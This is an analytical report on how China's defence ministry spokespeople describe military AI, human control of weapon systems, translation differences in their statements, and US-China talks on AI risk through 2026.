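# China's Ministry of National Defense and its public positions on military AI

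## The ministry, its spokespeople and the military AI programme they speak for

China's Ministry of National Defense deals with foreign militaries and journalists on behalf of the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party and state body chaired by Xi Jinping, rather than from the ministry. The PLA is building artificial intelligence into its weapons, planning and command systems, a programme that Chinese officials call intelligentization (智能化). An officer from the ministry usually answers reporters' questions about the programme, although the ministry does not run it.

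### Who commands and who speaks

The defence minister commands no forces, and his engagements in 2026 give a fair picture of the job. Admiral Dong Jun, whose appointment CNA's *PLA UPDATE* (2024) reported in January 2024, spoke on 31 July at the ministry's reception for the PLA's 99th anniversary, and from 15 to 21 November he visited Italy and Britain for talks with their defence ministers. According to Xinhua's *China's defense chief vows to speed up development of advanced combat capabilities* (2026), he said at the reception that the PLA would develop such capabilities faster, which is the commission's responsibility.

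Arms control involves a third body, the foreign ministry, which writes and delivers China's papers at the UN. In November 2025 the government published its first white paper on arms control in twenty years. A foreign ministry spokesman explained it to reporters, as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 27, 2025* (2025) shows.

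The defence ministry and the commission are harder to tell apart in the press operation. *Media Relations in China's Military*, a study of the ministry's Information Office, dates the office to 2008 and describes it as an organ that serves the PLA. Xinhua's *【双语】国防部回应搞不搞演习* (2024) identified Senior Colonel Wu Qian as head of the ministry's Information Office in December 2024, and Senior Colonel Jiang Bin was its deputy director-general in June 2025. But when Senior Colonel Chen Xi first appeared as spokesman, on 16 June 2026, the ministry's own profile of him placed the office elsewhere. In *Senior Colonel Chen Xi debuts as national defense spokesman*, the China Daily reporter Jiang (2026) gives Chen's post as deputy head of the Information Office of the Office for International Military Cooperation, which is part of the Central Military Commission.

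The simplest reading is that one office works under two names and uses the ministry's name with outside audiences. That would put the spokespeople close to the commission but would not give them a say in its decisions.

### How a statement reaches the public

The ministry began holding monthly press conferences in 2011, for Chinese reporters only. It first admitted foreign media on 31 July 2014, at a session that Reuters said produced "little concrete news" (*China takes step at openness, allows foreigners at defence briefing*, 2014).

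The conference of 26 November 2026 illustrates the routine. China Military Online published the full written record as *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). Chen Xi held the conference at the commission's Office for International Military Cooperation from 3.00 to 4.21 p.m. He opened with three announcements about military diplomacy: an international seminar at the National Defense University, a disaster-relief exercise for Pacific navies in Nanjing, and a peacekeeping exercise in Brunei. He then took questions.

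The questioners appear in the record only as "reporter", and many of their questions begin "according to reports". Some questions are closer to invitations to speak. One reporter said the public was looking forward to seeing the air force's equipment at the Zhuhai air show in December, and asked for a comment. Chen replied that there were 33 types of equipment and more than 60 pieces, with one part of the display devoted to "unmanned combat". He began two other answers, on talks with the American military about safety at sea and on the navy's part in the air show, by saying that the navy had already released the news. The services have their own channels and sometimes announce news before the ministry's spokesman does.

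The military news site China Military Online posted the record that evening, crediting the ministry's website. Guangming Online reposted it the next morning as *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). Most Chinese readers probably saw a shorter version, such as *国防部新闻发言人就近期涉军问题发布消息并答记者问*, Wang's (2026) digest for the state news agency Xinhua. Wang left out the answer about the air force's display and another in which Chen denied that China takes part in arms races. The full record is worth reading for anyone interested in China's own build-up, because those were two of the more useful answers of the afternoon on that subject.

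Between press conferences, the spokespeople put out shorter releases. Chen issued one on 6 November and another on 13 November 2026, each answering four questions. The second, CNR's *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026), dealt with the American military, exchanges of young officers, Japan and the Philippines. These releases matter for this subject because they carried Chen's August remarks on intelligent forces and his November remarks on a stealth drone.

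Senior Colonel Zhang Xiaogang, the fourth of the recent spokespeople, led the August 2026 press conference. Guangming Online's *第十三届北京香山论坛将在北京国际会议中心举行* (2026) prints his announcement of a security forum in Beijing in Chinese, with the English below. The ministry publishes many of its answers in this bilingual form, but the Chinese version takes precedence. Above the English text of Jiang Bin's 13 June 2025 briefing, the Ministry of National Defense (2025) placed a notice that the English is "for reference" and that in any divergence "the Chinese text shall prevail". That English version is dated 24 June, eleven days after the briefing.

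The Chinese and English versions of the ministry's statements sometimes differ. On 7 August 2026 Chen announced a joint exercise of Chinese and Belarusian paratroopers. Xinhua's *【双语】中白将举行“神鹰-2026”空降兵联合训练* (2026) gives the dates as the middle and end of August in Chinese, but "mid and late October" in English. A loose translation of a policy phrase is harder to spot than a wrong month, and the ministry's best-known phrase on military AI is an example. In March 2026 Jiang Bin used the words 由人主导, literally "human-led", which appear as "human primacy" in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

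The ministry's English website does not necessarily mirror its Chinese one. Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's Ministry of National Defense Websites* (2025) compared the two for the first half of December 2024 and counted articles that appeared on both sites separately from those that appeared on only one.

### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

Chinese military writers divide the modernization of the PLA into three overlapping stages. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists them as mechanization (机械化), informatization (信息化) and intelligentization, and defines the last broadly as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence.

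Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, two researchers at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, explain the stages by what decides a war in each:

- In mechanized war, soldiers with machines gather quickly in large numbers and bring massed fire to bear on the enemy.
- Informatized war links the same soldiers and machines through command and communications networks, which multiplies their effect. People still do the fighting and machines assist them.
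- In intelligentized war the decisive thing is computing power. PLA-linked writers expect it to count for more than firepower, mobility and information put together.

At the Party Congress in October 2017, Xi called for the PLA to speed up intelligentization. In November 2020 Ren Guoqiang, then a ministry spokesman, told a press conference that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and had made major progress with informatization. Chai and Hsieh point out that Ren did not say whether the two had merged, and they take this omission as a sign of trouble. As late as March 2026, the Chinese military commentator Zhang Junshe said intelligentization had only just begun, in an interview published in the Global Times group's online edition (Guo 2026, *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读:新域新质作战力量是重点*).

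The most cited official text on the subject is the defence white paper of 24 July 2019, *China's National Defense in the New Era*. It is on the ministry's website, but the State Council Information Office published it, so it represents the position of the government as a whole. According to Chai and Hsieh, it was the first official document to use the term "intelligentized warfare". In the passage they quote, the white paper says that military use of AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the internet of things is accelerating. It says that weapons are becoming more precise at long range, more intelligent, stealthier and more often uncrewed. It adds that war is moving quickly towards its informatized form and that intelligentized warfare is showing its first signs (初现端倪).

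This modest claim describes a global trend and treats informatized war as the form now taking shape, with the next one barely in view. The passage contains nothing on how the PLA means to use AI or who would decide to fire. Bresnick found that, as of 2024, the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and judged that its definitions "remain purposefully vague".

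### What military authors write

Without guidance, outsiders turn to what Chinese officers and researchers publish under their own names. PLA Daily is the armed forces' newspaper, and China Military Online carries it on the web. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's research academy. None of them speaks for the ministry. Bresnick reports that the PLA reformed the academy and directed it to combine new technologies with new operational concepts.

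Ministry statements are easy to confuse with commentary and signed essays because the same websites publish them all. China Military Online runs the ministry's transcripts next to commentary. The ministry's own site has published signed essays on theory, and Chai and Hsieh cite one from 1 December 2020 by Yuan Yi, Xu Jinhua and Li Zhifei on merging the three stages. Such an essay gives the views of the people who signed it, while a ministry statement carries a spokesperson's name and a date.

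The military authors go much further than any spokesperson on AI and command. He Lei argued in PLA Daily on 8 August 2019 that intelligentized war was not far off. Chai and Hsieh cite the article for the idea that uncrewed vehicles will stop being mere tools and become combatants with varying degrees of autonomy. They draw on another PLA Daily article, by Wang Ronghui on 30 April 2019, to describe the role left for people. A person leaves the front line and becomes a "designer" in the rear, who stores tactical thinking in the weapons beforehand as algorithms and data. The machines then carry out the plan. In Chai and Hsieh's summary of this literature, commanders work jointly with AI, and in some situations the AI decides in their place.

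The two articles are forecasts rather than doctrine. They are now seven years old, and other Chinese specialists have been much less confident. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these and people in the defence industry another 16. Many of the authors had misgivings about using AI that commanders could not trust. They feared that such systems might start or widen a war, kill civilians or fire on their own side, and that they would be less useful in combat. They also complained of poor military data, weak sensors and inadequate testing standards.

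Bresnick does not claim that these writers have influence inside the PLA. Because open criticism of the armed forces can damage a career in China, he treats a recommendation to build some technology as evidence that the writer thinks it is lacking. The technical complaints predate the current generation of AI models and some are probably out of date, but the worry about machines that misjudge a crisis still applies. The articles show that Chinese military specialists were arguing about how much to hand over to software, a debate that the white paper does not reveal.

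### What the ministry says about China's own systems

The PLA displays its uncrewed weapons openly. At the Victory Day parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, it showed land, sea and air systems in their own formations. On 10 March 2026, Zhang Xiaogang listed the purposes of that year's increase in defence spending. Guo reports that this was the first such list to put intelligentization alongside mechanization and informatization. The second item was to build up "new-domain" forces, the official label for units with new kinds of capability, until they exist in quantity, are fit for combat and work together as a system. Zhang was speaking that day for the military's delegation to the national legislature, not for the ministry, though he often speaks for both.

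The ministry's own clearest statement came five months later, in response to a speech by Xi. Shortly before the PLA's anniversary on 1 August, Xi called on the armed forces to make more use of AI and to develop an "intelligent military system", as PTI's *Enhance use of AI to develop ‘intelligent military’* (2026) reported. On 7 August a reporter asked Chen Xi how the military would study and carry out the speech. In his reply, published in China Military Online's *国防部：推动基本实现国防和军队现代化取得决定性进展*, Chen said the military would speed up the supply of advanced combat power and "gradually build an intelligent military system" (逐步构建智能化军事体系). Both commitments were part of a list of duties that starts with the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces.

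In this answer, Chen was passing on an instruction. It confirms that an AI-based force is official policy at the highest level, but it doesn't mention a weapon, budget or date. More concrete news came from the press that week. On 4 August, Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, described an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources.

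On 6 November a reporter asked the spokesman, Chen, about the PLA's first ship-based stealth drone for both reconnaissance and strikes, which had successfully taken off from and landed on the amphibious assault ship Sichuan. The reporter added that some media thought the drone would extend the navy's reach and change the balance of power in the western Pacific. In CNR's *2026年11月上旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026), Chen named the drone as the GJ-21 (攻击-21) and called the take-off and landing an important step in building new-domain forces. He said that the military is guided by operational needs and keeps up with military technology elsewhere in the world, and that it modernizes its weapons entirely to protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests. He ended by describing China's defence policy as "defensive" and China as a force for peace.

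The reporter had asked about an effect, the shift in the Pacific balance, and Chen answered with a purpose. He did not dispute that the drone extends the navy's reach. He also gave no hint of how much the aircraft does without a human operator, which is what one would most want to know about it from the standpoint of AI. (AI by name did come up in the same release, in a different connection: Chen reported action against social media accounts that had used it to fabricate military news.)

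Chen took the same position on 26 November, when a reporter cited an Australian think tank's finding that the military gap between the United States and China had narrowed to its smallest ever. Chen replied that China follows a defensive policy, modernizes according to its security needs, and never enters an arms race with any country, but he did not say whether the gap had narrowed.

The ministry uses "defensive" broadly. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it counts preparations to use force over the island as defence. At the July reception Dong Jun called the armed forces a bulwark for national reunification. On 26 November, when asked about more than 100 Chinese naval and coast guard vessels in the western Pacific, Chen described the PLA's growing ability to fight for China's territorial integrity as entirely legitimate. An uncrewed system for use in a blockade of Taiwan would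 fit the ministry's definition, so one can infer little from the label about what a weapon can do or where the PLA might use it.

The spokesmen judge other people's weapons by a different test. On 13 November Chen condemned Japan for raising its defence budget and strengthening its "offensive" and long-range forces. He was judging Japan's capabilities, and he gave no credit to Tokyo's account of its motives. When a reporter at the conference two weeks later asked about Taiwan's plan to build 1,320 explosive uncrewed boats by the end of 2031, Chen compared the plan to an ant trying to shake a tree.

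## What the spokespeople say about human control, the United States and accusations against China

The ministry's spokesmen tend to bring up human control of military AI in answers about the United States, as they did on 30 November 2023, 11 March 2026 and 24 September 2026. When a reporter raised an accusation against China on 30 July 2026, the spokesman did not mention human control. Four answers are too few to prove a habit, but they show how the wording has changed over time and how much it differs between languages.

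### Wu Qian, November 2023

In 2023, a reporter cited media reports that China and the United States might agree to limit the unsupervised military use of AI, and asked for China's position.

Wu Qian began with China's record in an answer that China Military Online posted in both languages as *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023). He cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had recently announced at the third Belt and Road Forum, and China's UN position papers on military AI and AI ethics. He called on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. He said China opposed using an advantage in AI to endanger other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. Finally, he said China wanted talks to produce agreed norms that would prevent misuse of the weapon systems concerned and keep them under human control forever (永远).

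Wu did not say whether an agreement with Washington was coming. He said "China is willing to" (中方愿) work with others towards human control, an offer that can look like a broader commitment when the control clause is quoted alone. He did not say that the PLA already kept its own weapons under such control, or that it would do so if the talks produced no agreement.

Two English translations of Wu's remarks circulated. In the one on China Military Online, China is ready to "ensure human control over these weapon systems", without the "forever" of the Chinese text. Guangming Online carried the ministry's text the next morning with the phrase "absolute human control", which is as emphatic as the Chinese but describes the degree of control rather than its duration. Both translations omit the words "territorial security".

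### The "Terminator" answer, March 2026

By March 2026 the questions had become more pointed. One reporter said that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI tools heavily in operations against Venezuela and Iran, raising deep concern about the ethics of war.

The demand on companies probably refers to the dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude. Anthropic insisted on keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the US government then required agencies to phase out its products. In *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Fudan University researcher Jiang Tianjiao argued that current language models are too unpredictable and unstable for lethal autonomous weapons. He called for international red lines as soon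 as possible.

Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesman, was less specific. Tencent News reproduced his answer from the ministry's WeChat account as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026). He objected to four things:

- militarizing AI without restriction
- using AI as a tool to violate other countries' sovereignty
- letting AI influence decisions about war "excessively" (过度)
- giving algorithms power over life and death.

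He said these practices weaken ethical restraint and accountability in war, could lead to a loss of control, and might even make the disaster in the American film *The Terminator* come true.

Most of the objections on Jiang's list allow some military uses of AI. A military with some rules of its own is not using AI "without restriction", and AI may influence decisions about war up to a point that Jiang did not specify. The clause on sovereignty would not, by Beijing's reasoning, cover an AI-assisted campaign against Taiwan, because Beijing considers Taiwan part of China. Only the objection to algorithms with power over life and death is unqualified, and Jiang did not say what an army must do to avoid giving them that power.

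He then said in Chinese that China has always held that military AI should be human-led (由人主导). He opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance", a charge that Wu had not made in 2023. The English text has a clause that the Chinese text lacks: "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control".

The difference carried over into the news coverage. Xinhua put the clause about weapon systems in the opening sentence of its English report and left out *The Terminator*. Foreign readers therefore saw a fairly concrete demand about weapons, whereas the ministry's Chinese text mentioned only the film and a general principle. If the ministry's usual rule applies and the Chinese text prevails where the two differ, the demand about weapons was not part of the official position that day.

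The translator may have reused a familiar sentence from earlier statements, or the ministry may have wanted foreigners to hear something firmer. The first explanation seems more likely, because the missing clause reappeared in the Chinese version six months later.

### The two later answers of 2026

On 30 July a reporter asked about the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which China had just hosted. The reporter said some analysts believed that China was courting developing countries to build a Chinese-led system of rules for military AI. According to these analysts, Beijing was confronting the United States over AI in defence and trying to use rules to hold back American research.

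In the Ministry of National Defense transcript *2026年7月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), Jiang Bin said China firmly opposed stretching the concept of national security, politicizing and weaponizing AI, and starting a new arms race in the field. The rest of his answer was about Xi's speech to the conference and China's role as a provider of "international public goods". He did not address the claim about rules, nor did he say whether China wanted its own rules for military AI or whether such rules would bind the PLA as well as the Americans.

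Jiang probably used "weaponizing" to mean using AI as a tool against another country, for example by withholding technology. If so, the sentence is a complaint about American restrictions and does not rule out China putting AI into its own weapons. The word cannot have its plain meaning, because eight days later Chen Xi promised an "intelligent military system".

Xinhua's digest of the July conference changed Jiang's answer slightly. In the ministry's record, Jiang says Xi stressed that AI development should follow certain principles. In Wang's version, China believes that "all countries" should follow them, which turns a summary of Xi's speech into a call on other governments.

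Jiang discussed human control again on 24 September, when a reporter asked about American media reports that US forces were using AI widely in military operations. According to Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026), he said that military AI should be human-led and that weapon systems should always (始终) remain under human control and operate within international rules. He said in one Chinese sentence what the March answer had split between two languages. His statement also covered weapon systems in general and how all military AI should work. This was broader than Wu's 2023 wording, which referred to "relevant" weapon systems and a goal for talks.

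The wording of Sina's summary may not be exact. Sina posted it at 4.14 p.m., but the record of the conference, China's Ministry of National Defense's *2026年9月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), shows that Jiang was taking questions until 4.26. The headline gets the phrase "human-led" slightly wrong, and whoever typed the summary during the conference may also have left out the word "relevant".

Unlike the March remarks, the September answer, as Sina reported it, does not mention hegemony or killer robots. Xi was on a state visit to the United States that day, and Jiang told another questioner that China wanted stable and healthy relations between the two militaries. The visit may explain the milder tone, though Jiang still accused Washington at the same conference of turning space into a battlefield. A week earlier, Chu (2026) reported in *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* that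 the two governments remained divided on how to control the use of AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons.

The phrase about international rules had already appeared on 15 September in a PLA Daily commentary by Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Sciences, *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (2026). Xie wrote that technological progress must always remain under human control and operate within the effective constraint of international rules, and he presented this as the consensus of past delegates to the Beijing Xiangshan Forum. Jiang's sentence nine days later is nearly the same, with "weapon systems" in place of "technological progress". Both seem to have drawn on the same approved language, so new wording from a spokesperson may be weak evidence of new policy.

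### What would count as control

Neither Wu nor Jiang defined human control in these answers. An official could describe several ways of using armed drones as "human-led". An operator might approve every shot, or might watch the drones and call off a strike that looks wrong. A commander might instead choose an area and a type of target beforehand and let the software do the rest. "Human-led" might even describe the role of the "designer" in the rear whom a PLA Daily author imagined in 2019.

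It is also unclear which systems the spokesmen mean. The strike planning software that Semafor described in August helps commanders rank targets but does not fire weapons. It may therefore not count as a "weapon system", even though an officer who accepts its ranking has handed over much of the decision. Jiang came closest to covering such software in March, when he warned about AI that influences decisions "excessively", but he did not say how much influence would be excessive.

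Chinese diplomats use a different formula. On 23 September, the day before Jiang's latest answer, the ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that humans must always hold the final power of decision (最终决策权), according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). This is more demanding in one respect, because it requires a person to make a decision, whereas a weapon can be "under control" if someone is merely able to switch it off. Fu did not say whether he meant the decision to go to war, to launch a weapon or to hit a particular target. The American account of what Trump and Xi agreed in November is looser still, since it calls only for human involvement, according to the headline of Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

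Human control also depends on a working radio link. The Chinese specialists whom Bresnick studied worried about whether the PLA could maintain its communications in a high-intensity war. When the link fails, an uncrewed weapon has to stop, return or continue on its own. A promise that weapons will "always" remain under human control ought to rule out continuing on their own, but the spokespeople did not confirm this in any of the four answers.

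The spokesmen proposed no means of checking either, such as inspections, data exchanges or published PLA rules. Checking would be difficult even with goodwill on all sides. The same drone can attack with or without an operator's approval, depending on its software, so an inspector would learn little from looking at the aircraft.

### People-centered AI, and the Initiatives

The answers share phrases such as "people-centered" (以人为本) and "AI for good" (智能向善), which both appear in the 2023 and March 2026 statements. In July the second phrase became 向上向善, roughly "for the positive and for good", which Jiang credited to Xi's speech at the AI conference. The foreign ministry's official English version is "developing AI for the positive, for good". Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used it on 15 September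 in reply to a question about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down.

None of these phrases rules out any particular weapon. Spokespeople use them mainly to link military AI to China's sharing of technology and its help for poorer countries' development, where Beijing can point to more achievements than it can on weapons. They use the Global AI Governance Initiative in a similar way. Xie sums up its aims as AI that does good, stays safe and controllable, and benefits everyone fairly. By citing it, a spokesman can answer a question about weapons with a programme for AI as a whole.

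The Global Security Initiative, which Xi launched in 2022, is broader still. Its central claim is that no country should pursue its own security at the expense of others. On 24 September, Jiang praised it and the rest of the "four global initiatives" for going beyond bloc confrontation and zero-sum thinking. He was talking about the Xiangshan Forum, and he named military AI and security in space among the new problems it had taken up. In this framing, the danger comes from powers that seek dominance, which explains why spokespeople so often answer questions about software by talking about hegemony. The view is coherent, but it contains nothing that an engineer or a commander could apply.

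### Technology restrictions and military-civil fusion

The complaint about "stretching" national security is part of a wider dispute over who may buy advanced technology. Fu Cong made the complaint more fully at the Security Council, where he said that countries have the right to choose their own AI technology. He also said that exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides hold back progress, split technical standards and harm smaller countries in particular.

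The argument has some force on trade and development, but it does not address the security case for restrictions, which is that civilian technology reaches the PLA. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the civilian and military sectors share technology, firms and research. Jiang's remark in July that foreign delegates had seen how AI improves people's lives in China may well be true, but under this policy a company that improves people's lives can also supply the armed forces.

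Academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12 of the 59 articles that Bresnick studied closely. This is modest evidence that civilian academics and the military exchange ideas, but it doesn't measure how much civilian technology ends up in weapons.

### Words and practice

Bresnick also summarizes earlier work by his own centre, which found that the PLA had bought AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, predicting when equipment will need repair, navigation and target recognition. Other research he cites reports work on neural networks to guide missiles and hypersonic glide vehicles, and on autonomous air, ground, sea-surface and underwater vehicles.

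This list is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because the ministry's statements forbid very little. Target recognition software can be used in a system where an operator approves each shot or in a weapon that attacks whatever it recognizes. A purchase shows what the software is for, but usually not whether a person or the software makes the final decision to fire. Experts who spoke to Euronews for *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026) said the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear, despite the country's public displays of autonomous drones and "robot dogs".

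Bresnick's evidence suggests that much of the concern about control is real, at least among specialists. He presents their misgivings as a correction to some American accounts of Chinese thinking. The specialists were writing in Chinese for other Chinese experts, and over three-quarters of the 59 articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies, so they had little reason to feign these worries for a foreign audience. Xie's commentary, written more for public effect, names similar dangers: biased data that magnifies a strategic misjudgement, and autonomous systems that get out of control and escalate a conflict.

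The same literature is also full of enthusiasm for AI. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Many writers expected AI to speed up decisions and gradually remove people from the battlefield. Much of their worry was about reliability, which better AI would ease without any need for a person in charge. An officer who fears unreliable software can still be willing to let AI make decisions once it works well, so Bresnick's findings support the ministry's warnings about loss of control better than they support its promise of permanent human control.

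Bresnick cautions that the writers whose articles he studied may not know about the PLA's latest systems, and that censorship may have removed the most critical views.

The pattern of the spokesmen's own answers suggests that they use the principle of human control for messaging. They have stated it most firmly when discussing American weapons. Chen Xi had an obvious chance to apply it to a Chinese weapon when he was asked about the GJ-21 stealth drone, but he did not mention human control in the answer that CNR published.

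## Military and AI dialogue with the United States

China and the United States discuss military risk and AI in two separate sets of talks. Pentagon officials and PLA officers meet about encounters at sea, crisis communications and visits, and China's Ministry of National Defense reports on those meetings. Diplomats and technology officials handled the AI talks under Joe Biden, and the two countries' trade negotiators have handled them under Donald Trump. News coverage often merges the two sets of talks because the presidents tend to announce both at the same summit. The presidents discussed military AI in 2024 and, by the American account, again in 2026, but neither the defense officials nor those handling AI have announced any work on it.

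### Woodside and Geneva

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling its defence policy talks with the Pentagon, the two countries' maritime safety meetings and planned calls between regional commanders.

Biden and Xi restored military contacts when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They also agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, which the White House described as a way to address the risks of advanced systems. Neither government announced a pledge to keep AI out of drones and nuclear command, which some newspapers had predicted. Two weeks later, a reporter asked Wu Qian whether a limit on unsupervised military AI was coming.

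Military contacts resumed within weeks. The two countries' top uniformed officers spoke by video in December 2023, defence officials held policy talks at the Pentagon in January 2024, and officers met in Hawaii in April to discuss safety at sea. On 31 May Dong Jun met Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, in Singapore. Austin welcomed plans to convene a working group on crisis communications by the end of the year. Published accounts of these meetings mostly covered Taiwan, the South China Sea and other regional disputes.

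The United States and China held a day of talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after six months of arrangements. Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department met a delegation led by Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The Chinese side also brought officials responsible for science, industry and internet regulation, but the foreign ministry did not list the defence ministry among the participants. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

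### The nuclear commitment of November 2024

Biden and Xi held their last meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's account included the same two points. American officials had been asking for the nuclear commitment since at least that spring, pointing out that Britain and France had already made one.

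The commitment covers a single act, the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Several things that lead up to that act are outside it:

- **Early warning.** Software may still judge whether a set of radar and satellite signals is an incoming missile.
- **Decision support.** Software may still forecast what the enemy will do next, rank the possible responses and recommend one.
- **Verification.** Neither side offered the other a way to check anything, and neither defined "human control".

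A leader with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm generated by AI would still be in control under the Lima statement, because the leader would make the decision, even if it was based on the software's output. The commitment also doesn't apply to conventional weapons, which account for nearly all the systems that the ministry's spokesmen take questions about. The sentence on prudence does cover these weapons, but it prohibits nothing, and Wu had used almost the same words a year earlier.

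Xi probably gave up little in the Lima statement. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) had told a US congressional commission in February 2024 that China would probably hesitate to use AI for strategic or political decisions, because the technology was immature and Chinese leaders insist on tight political control, particularly over nuclear weapons. He expected the PLA to use AI much sooner for disrupting an enemy's command networks, controlling groups of drones, allocating scarce munitions and drafting battle plans, none of which the statement covers.

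Even so, both governments published the commitment in matching terms, which they have not done for any later statement on military AI. The ministry has made little use of it. When Jiang Bin talked about human control in March and September 2026, he relied on a general principle about weapons and military AI rather than the commitment.

### Defence contacts in 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025, but his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, did not speak to Dong until 9 September, by video. They met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October, a day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Hegseth then announced that he and Dong had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems. In November, officers from both sides met in Hawaii for the maritime talks. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in South Korea listed AI as a promising field for cooperation, alongside fighting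 telecom fraud and infectious disease.

### The Washington summit and the AI incident channel

CNR reported that Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Over the first two meetings they agreed on a new description of the relationship, "constructive strategic stability", which the ministry's spokesmen now repeat whenever a reporter asks about the American military.

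The AI agreement came out of the trade talks. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng to discuss trade and AI the weekend before the Washington summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI discussions as part of the economic and trade consultations.

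After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue".

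The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China had not fully agreed to this. When asked about the name on 26 September, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, Xinhua reported. Chinese officials continued to use "artificial intelligence" in their own statements.

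At the same summit the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes this to a one-page account from the Chinese foreign ministry, which it describes as "light on details". The memorandum is separate from the AI incident channel, which is also meant to get warnings across quickly but has no announced military role. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel.

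If faulty software caused an American or Chinese drone to misidentify a ship and fire on it, the event would be both a military crisis and an AI incident. The two governments have not said which line of communication they would use.

### Whether the dialogue has met, and whether it covers military AI

In September both governments referred to the "next" exchange, scheduled for November, so they seem to count the talks between Bessent's and He's teams as the first. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still described the talks as due, and noted that no one had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither side appears to have announced a separate session by early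 December. Officials may have held one quietly in Shenzhen, or they may count the presidents' conversation as that session.

The dialogue Bessent described in New York was mainly about AI companies' products. According to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test new models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI. The second topic could include weapons, but he did not mention them. Treasury officials would also be an unusual choice to negotiate over targeting software.

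On 20 November, a day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu report that he listed this among the main achievements of the trip. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a narrower agreement, on "major" military decisions, and notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

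In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is Xi's proposal rather than an agreed result, and it concerns AI in general. Xinhua's Chinese-language report does not mention military AI either. In that report, Trump proposes more cooperation on "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy. The only joint decision it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

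Bessent may still be right. Governments leave things out of these accounts, and Xi would have had no obvious reason to refuse such a mild request. But it is hard to hold a government to a promise that only the other side has published. Although the Lima commitment was much narrower, it is easier to hold China to it because Beijing publicly endorsed it.

The ministry had little visible part in any of this. Xinhua names Foreign Minister Wang Yi and He Lifeng among the Chinese officials at the Shenzhen meeting, but not Dong Jun, who was visiting Italy and Britain that week.

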